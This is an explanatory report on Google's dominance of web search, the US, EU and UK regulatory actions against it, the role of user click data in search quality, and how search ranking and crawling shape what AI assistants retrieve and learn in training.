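# Search-engine dominance and the regulation of web search in the age of AI assistants

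## How web search works and why AI systems depend on it

A web search engine finds web pages in answer to a query, the words that a person types or speaks. A general search engine does this for any subject, while a specialised one such as Skyscanner covers a single field. Google, which launched in 1998, runs by far the most used general search engine in the United States and Europe, and Microsoft's Bing is a distant second. Since late 2022, many people have also put their questions to conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These assistants use language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, most of it from web pages, and they may also search the web before replying. Courts and regulators had already spent years on Google's power over search, and they now have to consider what that power means for AI.

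### From a query to a results page

When someone searches for "ferry Mallaig to Eigg Sunday", the results come back in a fraction of a second because the search engine did most of the work earlier. It crawls and indexes pages all the time, and retrieves and ranks them only when a query arrives.

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. It works through a list of addresses, downloads the page at each one and adds any new links to the list. Googlebot, Google's crawler, will have found the ferry operator's timetable, the website of a guesthouse on the island and a walker's blog post from three summers ago this way. It also has to revisit pages, since timetables change with the season, but no crawler can revisit every page every day. Google allocates these visits partly by signals of a page's quality and popularity, according to Mehta (2025), the federal judge in the US antitrust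 case *United States v. Google LLC*.

The search index is the stored, searchable record of the crawled pages. In its simplest form, it lists the pages that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. Google also stores facts about each page, including the dates Googlebot first found and last visited it, and a spam score. A search runs against this record rather than the live web, so a page that no crawler has fetched cannot come up, and a timetable that changed this morning may come up in yesterday's version.

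Retrieving means pulling a set of candidate pages out of the index. The crude method is to take the pages that appear on the lists for "ferry", "Mallaig" and "Eigg" together. That would miss an operator's page headed "Small Isles sailings", which has the right content but uses different words. Modern engines therefore compare meaning as well. Their models turn the query and each page into strings of numbers, then pick out the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. RankEmbed, one of Google's ranking models, helps find good documents even when the query lacks certain terms. Mehta found that it particularly improved Google's answers to long-tail queries, which people rarely ask.

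Ranking orders the candidate pages by how useful they are likely to be. Each page's score combines many signals, such as how well the text matches the query, which other sites link to it, how recent it is and what earlier searchers clicked. Large engines have far more click data than small ones. Good ranking puts the current timetable first and the blog post with out-of-date times far below it. The results page shows these unpaid results alongside advertisements, maps and other features. On Google, it may open with an AI Overview, a generated answer to the query that appears above the links, and users can also switch to AI Mode, a separate conversational page.

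### Who has an index, and who has the users

Google's web index covers between 20 and 30 billion websites and hundreds of billions of pages, according to the company's own account in the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) report *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025). A new search engine has to build crawlers, fetch pages, extract and process their information, and keep the index up to date as pages change. The cost depends far more on the size of the web than on the number of users, so an engine with a million users pays nearly as much for a complete index as one with a billion, but has much less advertising revenue to cover it.

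The expensive part of building a search index is making it complete. Witnesses in the US case described what the industry calls the "80-20 problem". With enough capital, a company can build an index that answers 80% of queries in the short to medium term. The other 20% are long-tail queries like the one about Eigg, which need very specific and often obscure sources. Publishers (anyone who puts content on a website) can make this harder for a newcomer, because the plaintiffs argued that Google's scale gives them a reason to admit Googlebot while blocking rival crawlers.

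Few companies have paid to build a large index of the web. Google had the world's largest by 2000, and when Ask.com turned away from its own search technology in 2010, only Google and Microsoft still crawled the English-language web on a large scale. The Competition and Markets Authority found the same two in October 2025. Brave, which also makes a browser, had a smaller index, and the small engine Mojeek also ran on its own infrastructure. Almost all the others relied on syndication, in which one search engine supplies results or ads for another to show as part of its own service. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, for instance, take their unpaid results from Bing. A user who switches from Google to either of them gets a different product, perhaps with different privacy terms, but the unpaid results are still selected by Microsoft.

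The concentration is even greater when measured by use. In the UK, Google held more than 90% of general search queries throughout the period from January 2018 to June 2025, and Bing held less than 5%. The European Commission also puts Google's share in Europe above 90% in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*, which concerned Google's parent company and ended in a decision of July 2026. In the US, Mehta relied on older figures, which showed Google's share of queries rising from 80% in 2009 to 89.2% in 2020, with nearly 95% on mobile devices. He found in September 2025 that no existing rival had taken share from Google. Worldwide, the analytics firm StatCounter put Google's share just under 90% in the last three months of 2024, its first figure below 90% in almost a decade. StatCounter counts visits that arrive at websites from search engines, so it doesn't count searches that end on the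 results page without a click.

Google's share also depends on what counts as a search. The CMA's figure of more than 90% already includes queries to AI assistants that trigger a web search. When the regulator counted every query to an assistant, Google's UK share for June 2025 was between 70% and 80%. ChatGPT alone then received 10% to 15% as many queries as Google Search, up from less than 5% six months earlier. The broader count probably understates Google's hold on search, since it includes requests that no search engine would have received, such as drafting letters and writing code.

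### Training and grounding

A language model first draws on the web during training. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that together predict the next token, a short word or piece of a word, in a passage of text. Developers run enormous amounts of text through it and adjust the numbers until the predictions improve. Given the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a trained model continues with 1809 because its training text makes that continuation likely. Most of the text comes from public web pages, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the full version of Mehta's ruling. Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both its search engine and the corpus used to train its Gemini models. Meta, by contrast, trained its Llama models on data from open sources, so a developer can train a model without owning a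 search engine. A trained model does not hold an exact copy of its training text. It is more reliable on facts that appeared often than on obscure ones, and it has no information about events after the training data ends. Updating the model by retraining it takes weeks or months.

Grounding makes up for these gaps when the assistant answers a question. If a user asks about the Sunday ferry to Eigg, the software can turn the request into a search query, send it to a search engine and pass text from the resulting pages to the language model as the basis for its answer. The usual technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, described to the court a version in which the system composes its answer from the first ten results, which means it ignores the eleventh page however good it is. A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact,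 so the quality of the results directly affects the quality of the answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started building its own index after trouble with the quality of outside suppliers.

### The argument about who selects

Whoever decides which pages appear in search results may also decide much of what AI systems say, but only if AI answers depend on those results and a few companies select them. Market shares do not establish either condition, because they count searches by people, and an AI assistant may use a different search engine. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, grounds its answers in Bing, which few people choose for their own searches, so Microsoft may hold some of this power. Not every answer involves a search, either. According to the Competition and Markets Authority, only 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's queries in June 2025 produced an answer grounded in search, up from 1% to 2%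 the previous September. Perplexity, an AI company whose product is built around search, grounded the vast majority.

The worry predates generative AI. In *Shaping the Web* (2000), Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued that search engines raise political as well as technical questions because they systematically exclude some sites and kinds of site and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. The crawler may never add a site to the index, or the ranking may place it so low that nobody sees it. Introna and Nissenbaum thought this conflicted with the openness that had won the web public support, and they doubted that market competition would fix it.

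Every search engine has to select among pages, because one that treated them all alike would be useless. Complaints about this selection therefore have force only if it consistently favours some kinds of source for reasons that have little to do with searchers' needs, and if searchers cannot easily notice this or switch to another engine. Both conditions need evidence beyond a large market share.

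In *Situating Search* (2022), Chirag Shah and Emily Bender extended the concern to language models. They were responding to proposals to have a model generate information directly instead of returning a list of documents. Someone with a list can compare sources, check where a statement comes from and find something unexpected. Shah and Bender argued that a generated answer removes much of that opportunity and obscures where its contents came from. Together with the earlier argument, this suggests that selection could matter more for an assistant than for a results page, because the reader may never see the sources that were left out.

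### The US finding and the three legal regimes

On 5 August 2024 Judge Mehta ruled that Google had violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the US law against monopolisation, by unlawfully maintaining monopolies in general search services and in the text advertisements that accompany them. The Department of Justice and 11 states had sued in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories sued two months later. Google had paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions of dollars to make it the default search engine, the one a device or browser uses unless the user changes it. *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the judge treated these contracts as exclusive in practice even where they did not formally require it. The contracts covered about half of all US queries. He found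 that they shut rivals out of the best route to users, denied them the queries they needed to improve, discouraged investment and let Google raise its advertising prices. He also credited Google's engineers and business decisions with producing the best search engine in the industry. Google said it would appeal. The ruling concerns how Google distributes its search engine. The court rejected some states' claim that Google unlawfully favoured its own services, so the monopoly finding is not evidence that Google skews what people read.

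When the court turned to remedies in 2025, Mehta wrote that the proceedings were as much about keeping Google's dominance from carrying over into generative AI as about competition between search engines. The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) lasts six years. It bars exclusive distribution contracts and requires Google to share certain index and user-interaction data with firms certified as Qualified Competitors, and to offer them syndicated results and ads. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing duties on companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, including a duty to share anonymised search data. The Commission can specify in a binding decision how a gatekeeper must meet a duty, as it did for data sharing on 16 July 2026. In the United Kingdom, the CMA designated Google in October 2025 as having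 strategic market status in general search. For five years, the designation allows the CMA to impose binding conduct requirements on matters such as fair dealing, open choice and transparency.

A US court may order only remedies that fit the violation it has found, so Mehta refused to make Google give website publishers more choice over how their content is used. The Commission and the CMA can act without proving wrongdoing, though the Commission must keep to the duties listed in the DMA. The British designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it might add later if more people come to use it for general search.

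## How user data keeps a large search engine ahead

Every search leaves a record that can improve later searches. If most people who look up the Sunday ferry to Eigg skip the first result and open the second, the engine's operator has good evidence that the second page should move up. An engine with more users gathers more of this evidence, and better results bring it more users. Few people deny that this feedback loop exists, but its strength is disputed. If Google leads mainly because its engineers have built better software, a rival with enough talent and money could catch up, and regulators would have little reason to step in. Those resources may not be enough if Google leads because it holds records that nobody else can collect.

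### How clicks feed back into results

Besides clicks, Google records how long a user hovers over a link, and whether and how quickly the user comes back from a page. In its ruling that Google had broken the law, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) described how Google uses this data at each stage of search. Google can see which sites people visit, so its crawler, Googlebot, can return to the New York Times more often than to a site with few readers. Google also uses queries to learn which subjects its index has to cover. John Giannandrea, a former head of search at Google, testified that clicks were not particularly important for indexing, but an expert for the plaintiffs testified that they help Google decide which pages to keep.

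Past searches also help Google interpret new ones. When someone types "recieve", sees poor results and tries again with "receive", Google learns the correct spelling, and millions of such corrections make a good spell checker. One of Google's ranking signals, query-based salient terms, uses about 13 months of user data to work out which words a relevant page ought to contain. It can connect "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" with "White House", for example.

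Advertising revenue strengthens the loop. The remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) describes how better results attract users, users attract advertisers, and their spending pays for further investment and for default placements, which bring in more queries. A small engine gets few queries, so its results on unusual subjects are weak, users leave, and revenue falls. Judge Mehta wrote that the loop is a feature of the search market and that Google's contracts did not create it. The contracts strengthened it in Google's favour by steering so many queries to Google.

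Economic theory suggests why investors might stay out of such a market. In a model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller (2021), user data makes each improvement cheaper to develop. If a challenger launches a better product, the leader can imitate it at lower cost and regain the lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund challengers, and without challengers the leader also has less reason to innovate. The prediction about investors fits the US evidence better than the one about the leader, since Mehta found that Google had innovated consistently.

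### Glue and RankEmbed

Two Google systems became central to the US case when the court had to decide which records rivals should receive. One of them, Glue, is essentially an enormous log. For each search, it stores the query's text and language, the user's location and device type, the links and other features Google displayed, and what the user did with them. It also stores Google's interpretation of the query, such as a spelling correction.

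Navboost, an important part of Glue, covers the ordinary web results. It is close to a giant table showing which pages people clicked after which queries, and Google's engineers describe it as a memorisation system. It can rank a ferry timetable well without analysing its content, using only the record that people clicked on that page after typing the same query. Google fills the table with 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the same amount, which implies that Google was receiving about 16 times as many queries.

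Google also keeps a faster version called Instant Glue, which uses only the last 24 hours of logs and runs about ten minutes behind events, according to a company document quoted by the plaintiffs' expert in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023). Another document gave the example of the query "nice pictures" on the day of an attack in Nice, France. Most people typing it that day wanted news from the city, so Instant Glue would remove the block of attractive images that Google normally showed.

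RankEmbed matches pages to queries by meaning, and it can apply the patterns it learns to queries nobody has typed before. Google trains it on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores of result quality. It uses a hundredth of the training data that earlier ranking models used, yet it produces better results. Both sides of the argument can cite it, because it shows that good engineering can get more from a small amount of data and that Google still uses clicks to train one of its best models. Mehta ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed, but not the models themselves.

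### Why rare queries matter most

The court found that US users enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, also compared the variety of queries, using 3.7 million different phrases that people had searched for on Google, Bing or both over seven days. People searched for 93% of the phrases only on Google, 4.8% only on Bing, and about 2% on both.

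The study counts each phrase once, however many people typed it, so it does not show that Bing was unprepared for 93% of searches. The result is largely another measure of volume, because a phrase that only one person types in a week goes to whichever engine that person uses, usually Google. But phrases seen only once are still valuable to an engine that learns from past searches, as a simple calculation shows.

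Suppose, for illustration, that one engine receives 9 billion queries a day and another receives 1 billion, and that a particular query makes up one in every 100 billion on both. Over 30 days, the large engine handles 270 billion queries and would receive this one 2.7 times on average. The small engine handles 30 billion and would receive it 0.3 times on average. If searches arrive independently, the chance of receiving a query at least once is 1 − e^(−m), where m is the average number of times the engine would receive it and e is about 2.718. This gives the following results, with a common query for comparison.

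| | 9 billion queries a day | 1 billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| Rare query: expected sightings in 30 days | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Rare query: chance of at least one sighting in 30 days | 93% | 26% |
| Rare query: expected sightings in 13 months | about 36 | about 4 |
| Common query (one in a million): expected sightings in 30 days | 270,000 | 30,000 |

The large engine receives each query in the table nine times as often as the small one, but this matters only for the rare query. With 30,000 searches for the common query, the small engine can measure how often people choose a given result to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody would notice the extra precision from 270,000. The small engine probably has no record of the rare query after a month. If both engines kept data for 13 months, as Google does for Navboost, the small one would have about four sightings and the large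 one 36, and four clicks are weak evidence about which of ten pages is best. The example overstates the problem in one respect, because engines can also use evidence from similar queries.

How much this gap matters depends on how many searches are rare, or "long-tail". According to a Google document, long-tail queries made up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct queries. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that more than 38% of Bing searches over 12 months were for queries that people had made fewer than 100 times. OpenAI's Nick Turley told the court that a little over half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on long-tail queries.

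Many rare queries are local. The right answer to "best restaurants near me" can change within a short distance, so clicks from one neighbourhood are of limited use in another. Fresh queries are hard for a different reason, because the words may be common while their meaning changes. Someone who searches for "us open" probably wants golf in June and tennis in September. A Microsoft witness said that Bing struggles with long-tail, local and fresh queries partly because it sees them so rarely, and DuckDuckGo's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, said that most of the queries his company receives are relatively new to it. Both companies stood to gain from an order to share data, but their testimony is consistent with the arithmetic.

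### What economists have measured

Comparing Google with a smaller search engine cannot separate the effect of user data from that of engineering, because Google has more of both. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that avoided this problem at Cliqz, a small Munich search engine that closed soon afterwards. Cliqz kept its algorithm and index fixed and changed only the amount of user data the algorithm could use.

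Cliqz's software collected anonymised records of what its users searched for and clicked, whichever search engine they were using. The company sorted its German users' queries from one week in April 2020 into five groups by frequency. The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group, and Cliqz produced results for all 5,000 at 12 levels of data, from 100% down to 0.1%. To simulate a smaller engine, they reduced the recorded clicks in proportion and rounded down, so a page with ten clicks had five at the 50% level, one at 10% and none at 1%. Two research assistants and 563 paid online workers then rated results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale. They also rated results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine each result came from.

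For the most popular 5% of queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and the raters judged them similar in quality to Google's. For the other 95%, the results were much worse and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Google's ratings fell only slightly from the most popular queries to the rarest. In a second test, the number of Cliqz's top five results that matched Google's followed the same pattern.

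This is the best evidence that data itself improves results, but Cliqz was tiny, so the experiment shows what more data does for a new entrant and reveals little about a company the size of Microsoft. The researchers acknowledge that it cannot show whether Cliqz would ever have matched Google. They regard their estimates as conservative, partly because an engine with less data would also have trained a worse algorithm. For the rarest queries, however, the rounding may have inflated the estimates. A page with a single recorded click lost it as soon as the researchers removed any data, whereas deleting half the records at random would have kept half of such clicks.

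The paper's most quoted figure, that rare queries make up 74% of traffic, is far above Google's own estimate of a third. An earlier study by Di He and colleagues (2017), which used several hundred billion searches from two large engines, found that popular queries make up most traffic. The difference probably comes from sample size. Cliqz saw its rarest group of queries about once a week each, but Google may have received some of them thousands of times in that week. The 74% therefore describes how much traffic looks rare to a small newcomer. It is the right figure for judging a newcomer's difficulties, but not for describing search as a whole.

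Other studies have found an effect in the same direction. A study by He and colleagues measured quality by how often people clicked the top result, and found that it rose with the number of past searches, but by less and less. Using Yahoo records, Schäfer and Sapi found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that more data improved results and that an engine learned faster when it could also follow individual users. Sapi works at the European Commission, which enforces the EU's data-sharing rules. Both studies observed ordinary searches, so they cannot fully rule out that frequent queries are easier to answer.

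In a field experiment reported in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller Chinese search engine that used data from the market leader, and cut off the supply for some users. Clicks on search suggestions fell by 4.6% on average. The result concerns suggestions rather than the ranking of pages. The supply may also have included some of the leader's engineering along with its data, so the 4.6% is not a clean estimate of the value of raw search records.

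Klein and colleagues conclude that compulsory data sharing is necessary for more competition in search, but probably not sufficient. The evidence that it is not sufficient is stronger. In its *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, also expects little from sharing alone, because Google would keep its other advantages, including its default deals. Klein and colleagues' results do not establish that sharing is necessary, because their experiment held engineering constant and so cannot show that better engineering would have failed to close the gap.

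### Google's case that engineering explains the lead

Google's expert, Edward Fox, tested how much user data contributes to Google's search quality. The company retrained six of its ranking components, apparently including Navboost and a later version of RankEmbed, on less user data, and compared the results with those of an unchanged copy. Human raters scored the top five results using information satisfaction, Google's measure of quality. The retrained version scored 0.113 points lower, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true loss might have been zero. Google scored 3.924 points higher than Bing on the same measure. Fox concluded that user data explained about 3% of that gap and that something else explained the rest.

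Oard argued that 0.113 was too low because Google had retrained only components chosen for their effect on ordinary web links, leaving out those that handle indexing, spelling and the layout of the whole page. Fox had never said that Google retrained Glue, which helps decide whether features such as maps appear and where. The frozen system also could not test the value of fresh clicks or of the ideas engineers get from studying queries that went badly. Oard thought 3.924 was too high because Google trains its own components on the raters' scores and Bing does not, the raters judged every page as it would appear on a phone, and some comparisons collected Bing's results without giving Bing the user's location.

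These objections weaken the 3% figure but don't include a better estimate. Oard also reported that the same experiment found a substantial effect on long-tail queries, which agrees with the Cliqz results, but the numbers are redacted in the public version of his testimony. He argued that small differences on this scale can matter, citing evidence from Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower its score by about half a point. The loss measured in the experiment was a little under a quarter of that drop, while the gap between Bing and Google was nearly eight times as large as the drop.

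On the day Oard testified, Google's side stressed that nobody had measured how much rivals would gain from more user data. In the transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023), a witness who appears to be Oard was asked whether Bing would improve substantially if Microsoft's user data doubled. He said he suspected it would, but that he didn't know and would need an experiment to find out.

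Google's practice partly supports its claim that more user data brings diminishing returns. In 2017 it cut the data behind Navboost from 18 months to 13, and Nayak testified that at some point more data is usually not worth the cost of processing it. The court accepted that returns diminish but found it far from established at what point they do. It also noted that Google still pays to store very large amounts of data, and that an engine with little data gains most from each addition. Data that Google discards may therefore still be valuable to DuckDuckGo.

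The strongest evidence for the engineering explanation is that Bing's desktop results are about as good as Google's, although Bing has far less data. Google is well ahead on mobile devices, which could be because its data advantage is greatest there or because Microsoft was late to build for phones, as the court also found. Klein and colleagues offer a further test. Google's share of searches barely moved after Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and, in February 2023, added ChatGPT's technology to Bing, a very large improvement in its software. But market share is a poor measure of quality when defaults direct so many searches, and Bing may have improved without people noticing.

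### Whether language models reduce the need for clicks

If a language model can read a page and judge whether it answers a query, a search engine may be able to rank the page without first recording thousands of clicks on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google's older ranking systems learned from as many as a trillion examples of user behaviour, while its newer ones need about a billion. One of the newer systems, a language model called MUM, learned mostly from web pages, with some click data added, and performed at essentially human level on Google's newer tests. Neeva, a small search engine, used machine learning to build a spell checker without relying entirely on user data.

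The witnesses thought click data was still useful. Neeva's co-founder, Sridhar Ramaswamy, said that it still helps enormously in finding the most relevant pages for a query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, expected the role of user data to shrink but not to disappear. Google had kept Navboost alongside MUM, partly because its engineers could understand and control Navboost more easily. Navboost also still did better than language models on fresh results.

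That testimony dates from 2023, and language models have improved greatly since then. Mehta repeated in September 2025 that generative AI had not yet removed the need for user data, but he was relying on the earlier findings. He also found no proof that Google's advantage in search data made its AI answers better than its rivals'. Whether it does depends on how assistants find their sources.

Better models will probably help small engines most with queries whose answer is clear from the text of a page. According to a 2018 Google document, human raters may not understand technical queries and cannot accurately judge how popular something is. A good language model could now handle many of the technical queries, but it cannot infer from page text alone which of two guesthouses on Eigg visitors prefer, or that a familiar phrase took on a new meaning this morning. Learning these things requires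 observing what people do, and Google observes far more of that than anyone else.

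## How search can shape what language models learn in training

Search engines influence AI answers most directly through grounding, but they can also influence training in four less direct ways. Developers may collect web pages using the same kind of link-based scores that search engines use. Many of those pages were written to rank well on Google. Google can use its own search data to train its own models. Finally, some developers train models to use a search engine by having them practise on real results. The case that search shapes answers in any of these ways is weaker than the case for grounding, because a page that Google ranks too low for an assistant to read can still enter a training set, as one page among billions.

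### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Much of what outsiders know about training data concerns Common Crawl, a small US nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and lets anyone use them for free. *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (Baack, 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, describes it as one of the most important sources of training data for generative AI. According to a summary on Common Crawl's website, 64% of the 47 language models that Baack examined had used a filtered version of the archive, which also supplied more than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. OpenAI and Anthropic now run their own crawlers, so the archive can show how selection works but doesn't account for everything that today's models learn from.

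The archive holds only a small part of the web. Its crawler, CCBot, fetches about three billion pages per cycle, according to Common Crawl. Google fetches billions every day, as the plaintiffs' computing expert noted in *Testimony of Prof. Gregory Durrett* (2025), his slides for the US remedies hearing. CCBot therefore has to choose, and it gives priority to websites with a high harmonic centrality. This score measures how few links separate a site from all the others:

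H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over every other site y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from site y to site x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no route to x adds nothing.

In this example, five websites have one page each. A tourist board and a guesthouse both link to a ferry operator, which links back to the tourist board. A walker's blog links to the guesthouse, and a new community page links to the blog. None of the five links to the community page.

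| Site | Direct links from other sites | Sum | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry operator | 2 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 | 2.83 |
| Tourist board | 1 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 | 2.08 |
| Guesthouse | 1 | 1 + 1/2 | 1.50 |
| Walker's blog | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Community page | 0 | none | 0 |

The tourist board, the guesthouse and the blog each have one incoming link. The tourist board scores twice as high as the blog because its link comes from the site that all the others lead to. The community page may have the only correct account of this winter's sailings, but the score does not depend on what a page contains. A low score does not necessarily exclude a page for good, because Common Crawl raises the score of addresses it has never fetched or has not fetched for a while, as Bakshi explains in *Paper Summary* (2024).

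Harmonic centrality resembles PageRank, the link-based score that Google has used since its early days, which gives a link more weight if the linking page scores well. Both favour established sites. However, search ranking depends on the query and draws on clicks, while harmonic centrality gives each site a single score and uses no records of what people searched for. It is also used only to choose which pages to fetch, and an archive doesn't rank its pages as search results.

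Common Crawl calculates harmonic centrality from its own data on links between sites, so Google doesn't directly affect the score. Google could still affect it indirectly, because people tend to link to sites they can find. Any such effect would fade slowly, since the ranking of sites by this score hardly changes from year to year.

### What survives the filters

Developers often discard more than 90% of the raw pages before training, according to *Craw4LLM* (Yu, Liu and Xiong, 2025). A typical example is DCLM, an open training set made from Common Crawl. Its developers used simple rules to remove spam and malformed text, deleted near-duplicates, and then scored the rest with a small classifier, a program trained on examples of good text. The classifier uses only the words on the page, so links, traffic and search position do not affect its scores.

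Crawling and quality filtering select for different things. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from Common Crawl, compared how fully the archive had covered 5.7 million websites with the share of each site's pages that passed a strict quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The study also simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages. When it visited the best-linked sites first, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as when it visited sites in random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each site's quality in advance would have collected four to eight times as many. Starting with the best-linked sites also cut the number of top-level domains, such as .uk and .com, from 422 to 223.

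Quality here means a classifier's estimate of how useful a page would be for training, and classifiers have biases. The DCLM classifier scored non-English sites far higher than English ones, while another favored English sites. The simulations also rearranged pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so they provide little evidence about the pages it missed. Ostendorff estimated that one crawl in early 2024 missed 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl knew. These pages came disproportionately from news publishers and scholarly repositories, and 23% were from sites ending in .uk. The estimate assumes that a site's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

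Ostendorff trained no models, but Yu and colleagues did. They simulated crawls of a 900-million-page collection and trained a model on the pages each crawl gathered. The model from a crawl that put the most-linked pages first reached 69.5% of the performance of a model trained on an ideal selection, compared with 78.1% for a random crawl and 95.3% for a crawl steered by a text classifier. On this evidence, a developer who chooses pages by their links, as search engines partly do, gets a worse model than one who chooses pages at random.

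In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) found more mixed results. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text from different parts of Common Crawl's link map, and tested them on 23 tasks. They measured a site's prominence mainly by betweenness, which counts how often it lies on the shortest route between two others, and did not use harmonic centrality. By betweenness, Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia are central, and a personal writing blog is on the fringe. Text from central sites improved symbolic and algorithmic reasoning by 1.4% compared with a random sample, and text from the fringe improved scientific and factual knowledge and common sense. Models trained on an equal mixture of the two scored 41.4% on average, against 39.8% for the random sample.

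A crawl that neglected poorly linked sites could therefore leave a model with less factual knowledge, although the differences are small and a developer can correct for them by changing the mixture. These experiments come close to testing whether prominence affects what models know, but they define prominence by links, and a site's position in Google's results may differ from its position in the link map. They also measure ability on benchmark tasks, so they do not show whether a model trained on central sites would favour particular companies, people or opinions.

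### Pages written to rank well

Google also affects training data by giving people a reason to write certain pages. Sites that depend on search traffic publish what their owners expect to rank, and crawlers collect those pages. This practice predates language models. In interview notes that became an exhibit in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a Google engineer recalled "content farms" that paid students 50 cents an article and produced thousands of articles on each topic. Google set up a team in response to identify authoritative sources. The engineer said that people still complained about the quality of pages and that AI was lowering it.

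The filters probably catch only some of this material. Filtering out near-duplicates removes copied articles, but not a thousand articles that make the same points in different words. A classifier is likely to reject a page stuffed with keywords, but a fluent, shallow explainer is harder to detect because it looks much like the educational text the classifier was trained to keep. A model can then learn errors that are repeated across many pages. If forty travel sites paraphrase the same out-of-date ferry time, the training data contains the wrong time forty times and the correct one perhaps once, from the operator's own page.

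Google's dominance only partly explains why people write web pages to rank well in search. Any popular search engine would attract such pages, and much of the advice that site owners follow would suit any engine. But when one company handles nine in ten searches, writers have a single ranking system to aim at, and a change to it can alter what people publish across the web. With several engines of similar size and different methods, the pressure would probably be less uniform. Google's influence can also discourage pages written for search, as when its measures against content farms reduced the reward for producing them.

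Some search marketers now try to get more of their text into AI models' training data. According to Common Crawl's website, they check their harmonic centrality in the hope that a higher score will bring more frequent crawling. Ostendorff's results suggest that this may not work, because a well-linked site is crawled more often but has no advantage when the text is filtered. His data don't show how much search-optimised text passes the filter, since neither the link scores nor the classifiers separate pages written for Google from pages written for readers. Measuring that would take a labelled corpus and two models, one trained with the optimised pages and one without.

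### What Google's search data adds to Gemini

Google differs from other developers in owning both a search engine and a leading family of models, so it could train Gemini on its records of queries and clicks. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not do this in pre-training, the first stage of training, which produces a base model. Eli Collins, a Google vice president, testified that the company had considered it and decided the benefits were not worth the cost. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said their companies did not use click data for base models either.

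The next stage is post-training, in which developers use smaller datasets to adapt a base model to particular tasks. The court found that Google's Search team adapts Gemini for its own purposes. One of the resulting models, MAGIT, writes the text of AI Overviews, and Google trains it on what a witness called "Search data". The plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was, how much Google used or how much difference it made. Mehta called the evidence that user-interaction data trains Gemini models "sparse" and declined to order Google to share any such data. He added that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over other assistants in factual accuracy.

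An internal Google email in Durrett's slides complicates this finding. In June 2024, an employee wrote that the team had just received approval to use several Search signals in Gemini's pre-training, to give more weight to "good, authoritative pages" and less to spam. The employee planned to experiment with sampling some pages more often and others less. The copy in the slides is blurred, but according to Search Engine World's *Google's Search Algorithm*, the email's subject line reads "PageRank for training data".

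The email and Collins's testimony can both be accurate, because Collins was talking about records of queries and clicks, while the email concerns scores that Google attaches to pages. Google develops some of its page signals from user behaviour, so clicks could influence how often Gemini is trained on a page even if the training text contains no click records. But the email documents only an approval and a plan, on a day when the team had just begun asking colleagues in Search for access. It does not show that Google trained a released model this way or that the signals helped.

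If Google did carry out the plan, it would be the most direct of the links between search ranking and training, because the company's judgement of which sites deserve trust would help set the mixture of data that a model learns from. It would affect only Google's own models. Rivals can get some of the same benefit without search data, because the classifier-led crawl that Yu and colleagues simulated came close to the ideal selection using only the text of pages.

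Critics of the ruling think Mehta underestimated the advantage. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, said that Google would keep "trillions of real-time search queries to train its models". Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objected that the judge had wrongly found that Google does not train its language models on search data at all. His finding covered only the use of click and query records in base models and left open their use in post-training. Brennan's statement is compatible with the evidence on MAGIT but conflicts with the testimony on pre-training, and the 2024 email does not show that she is right on that point.

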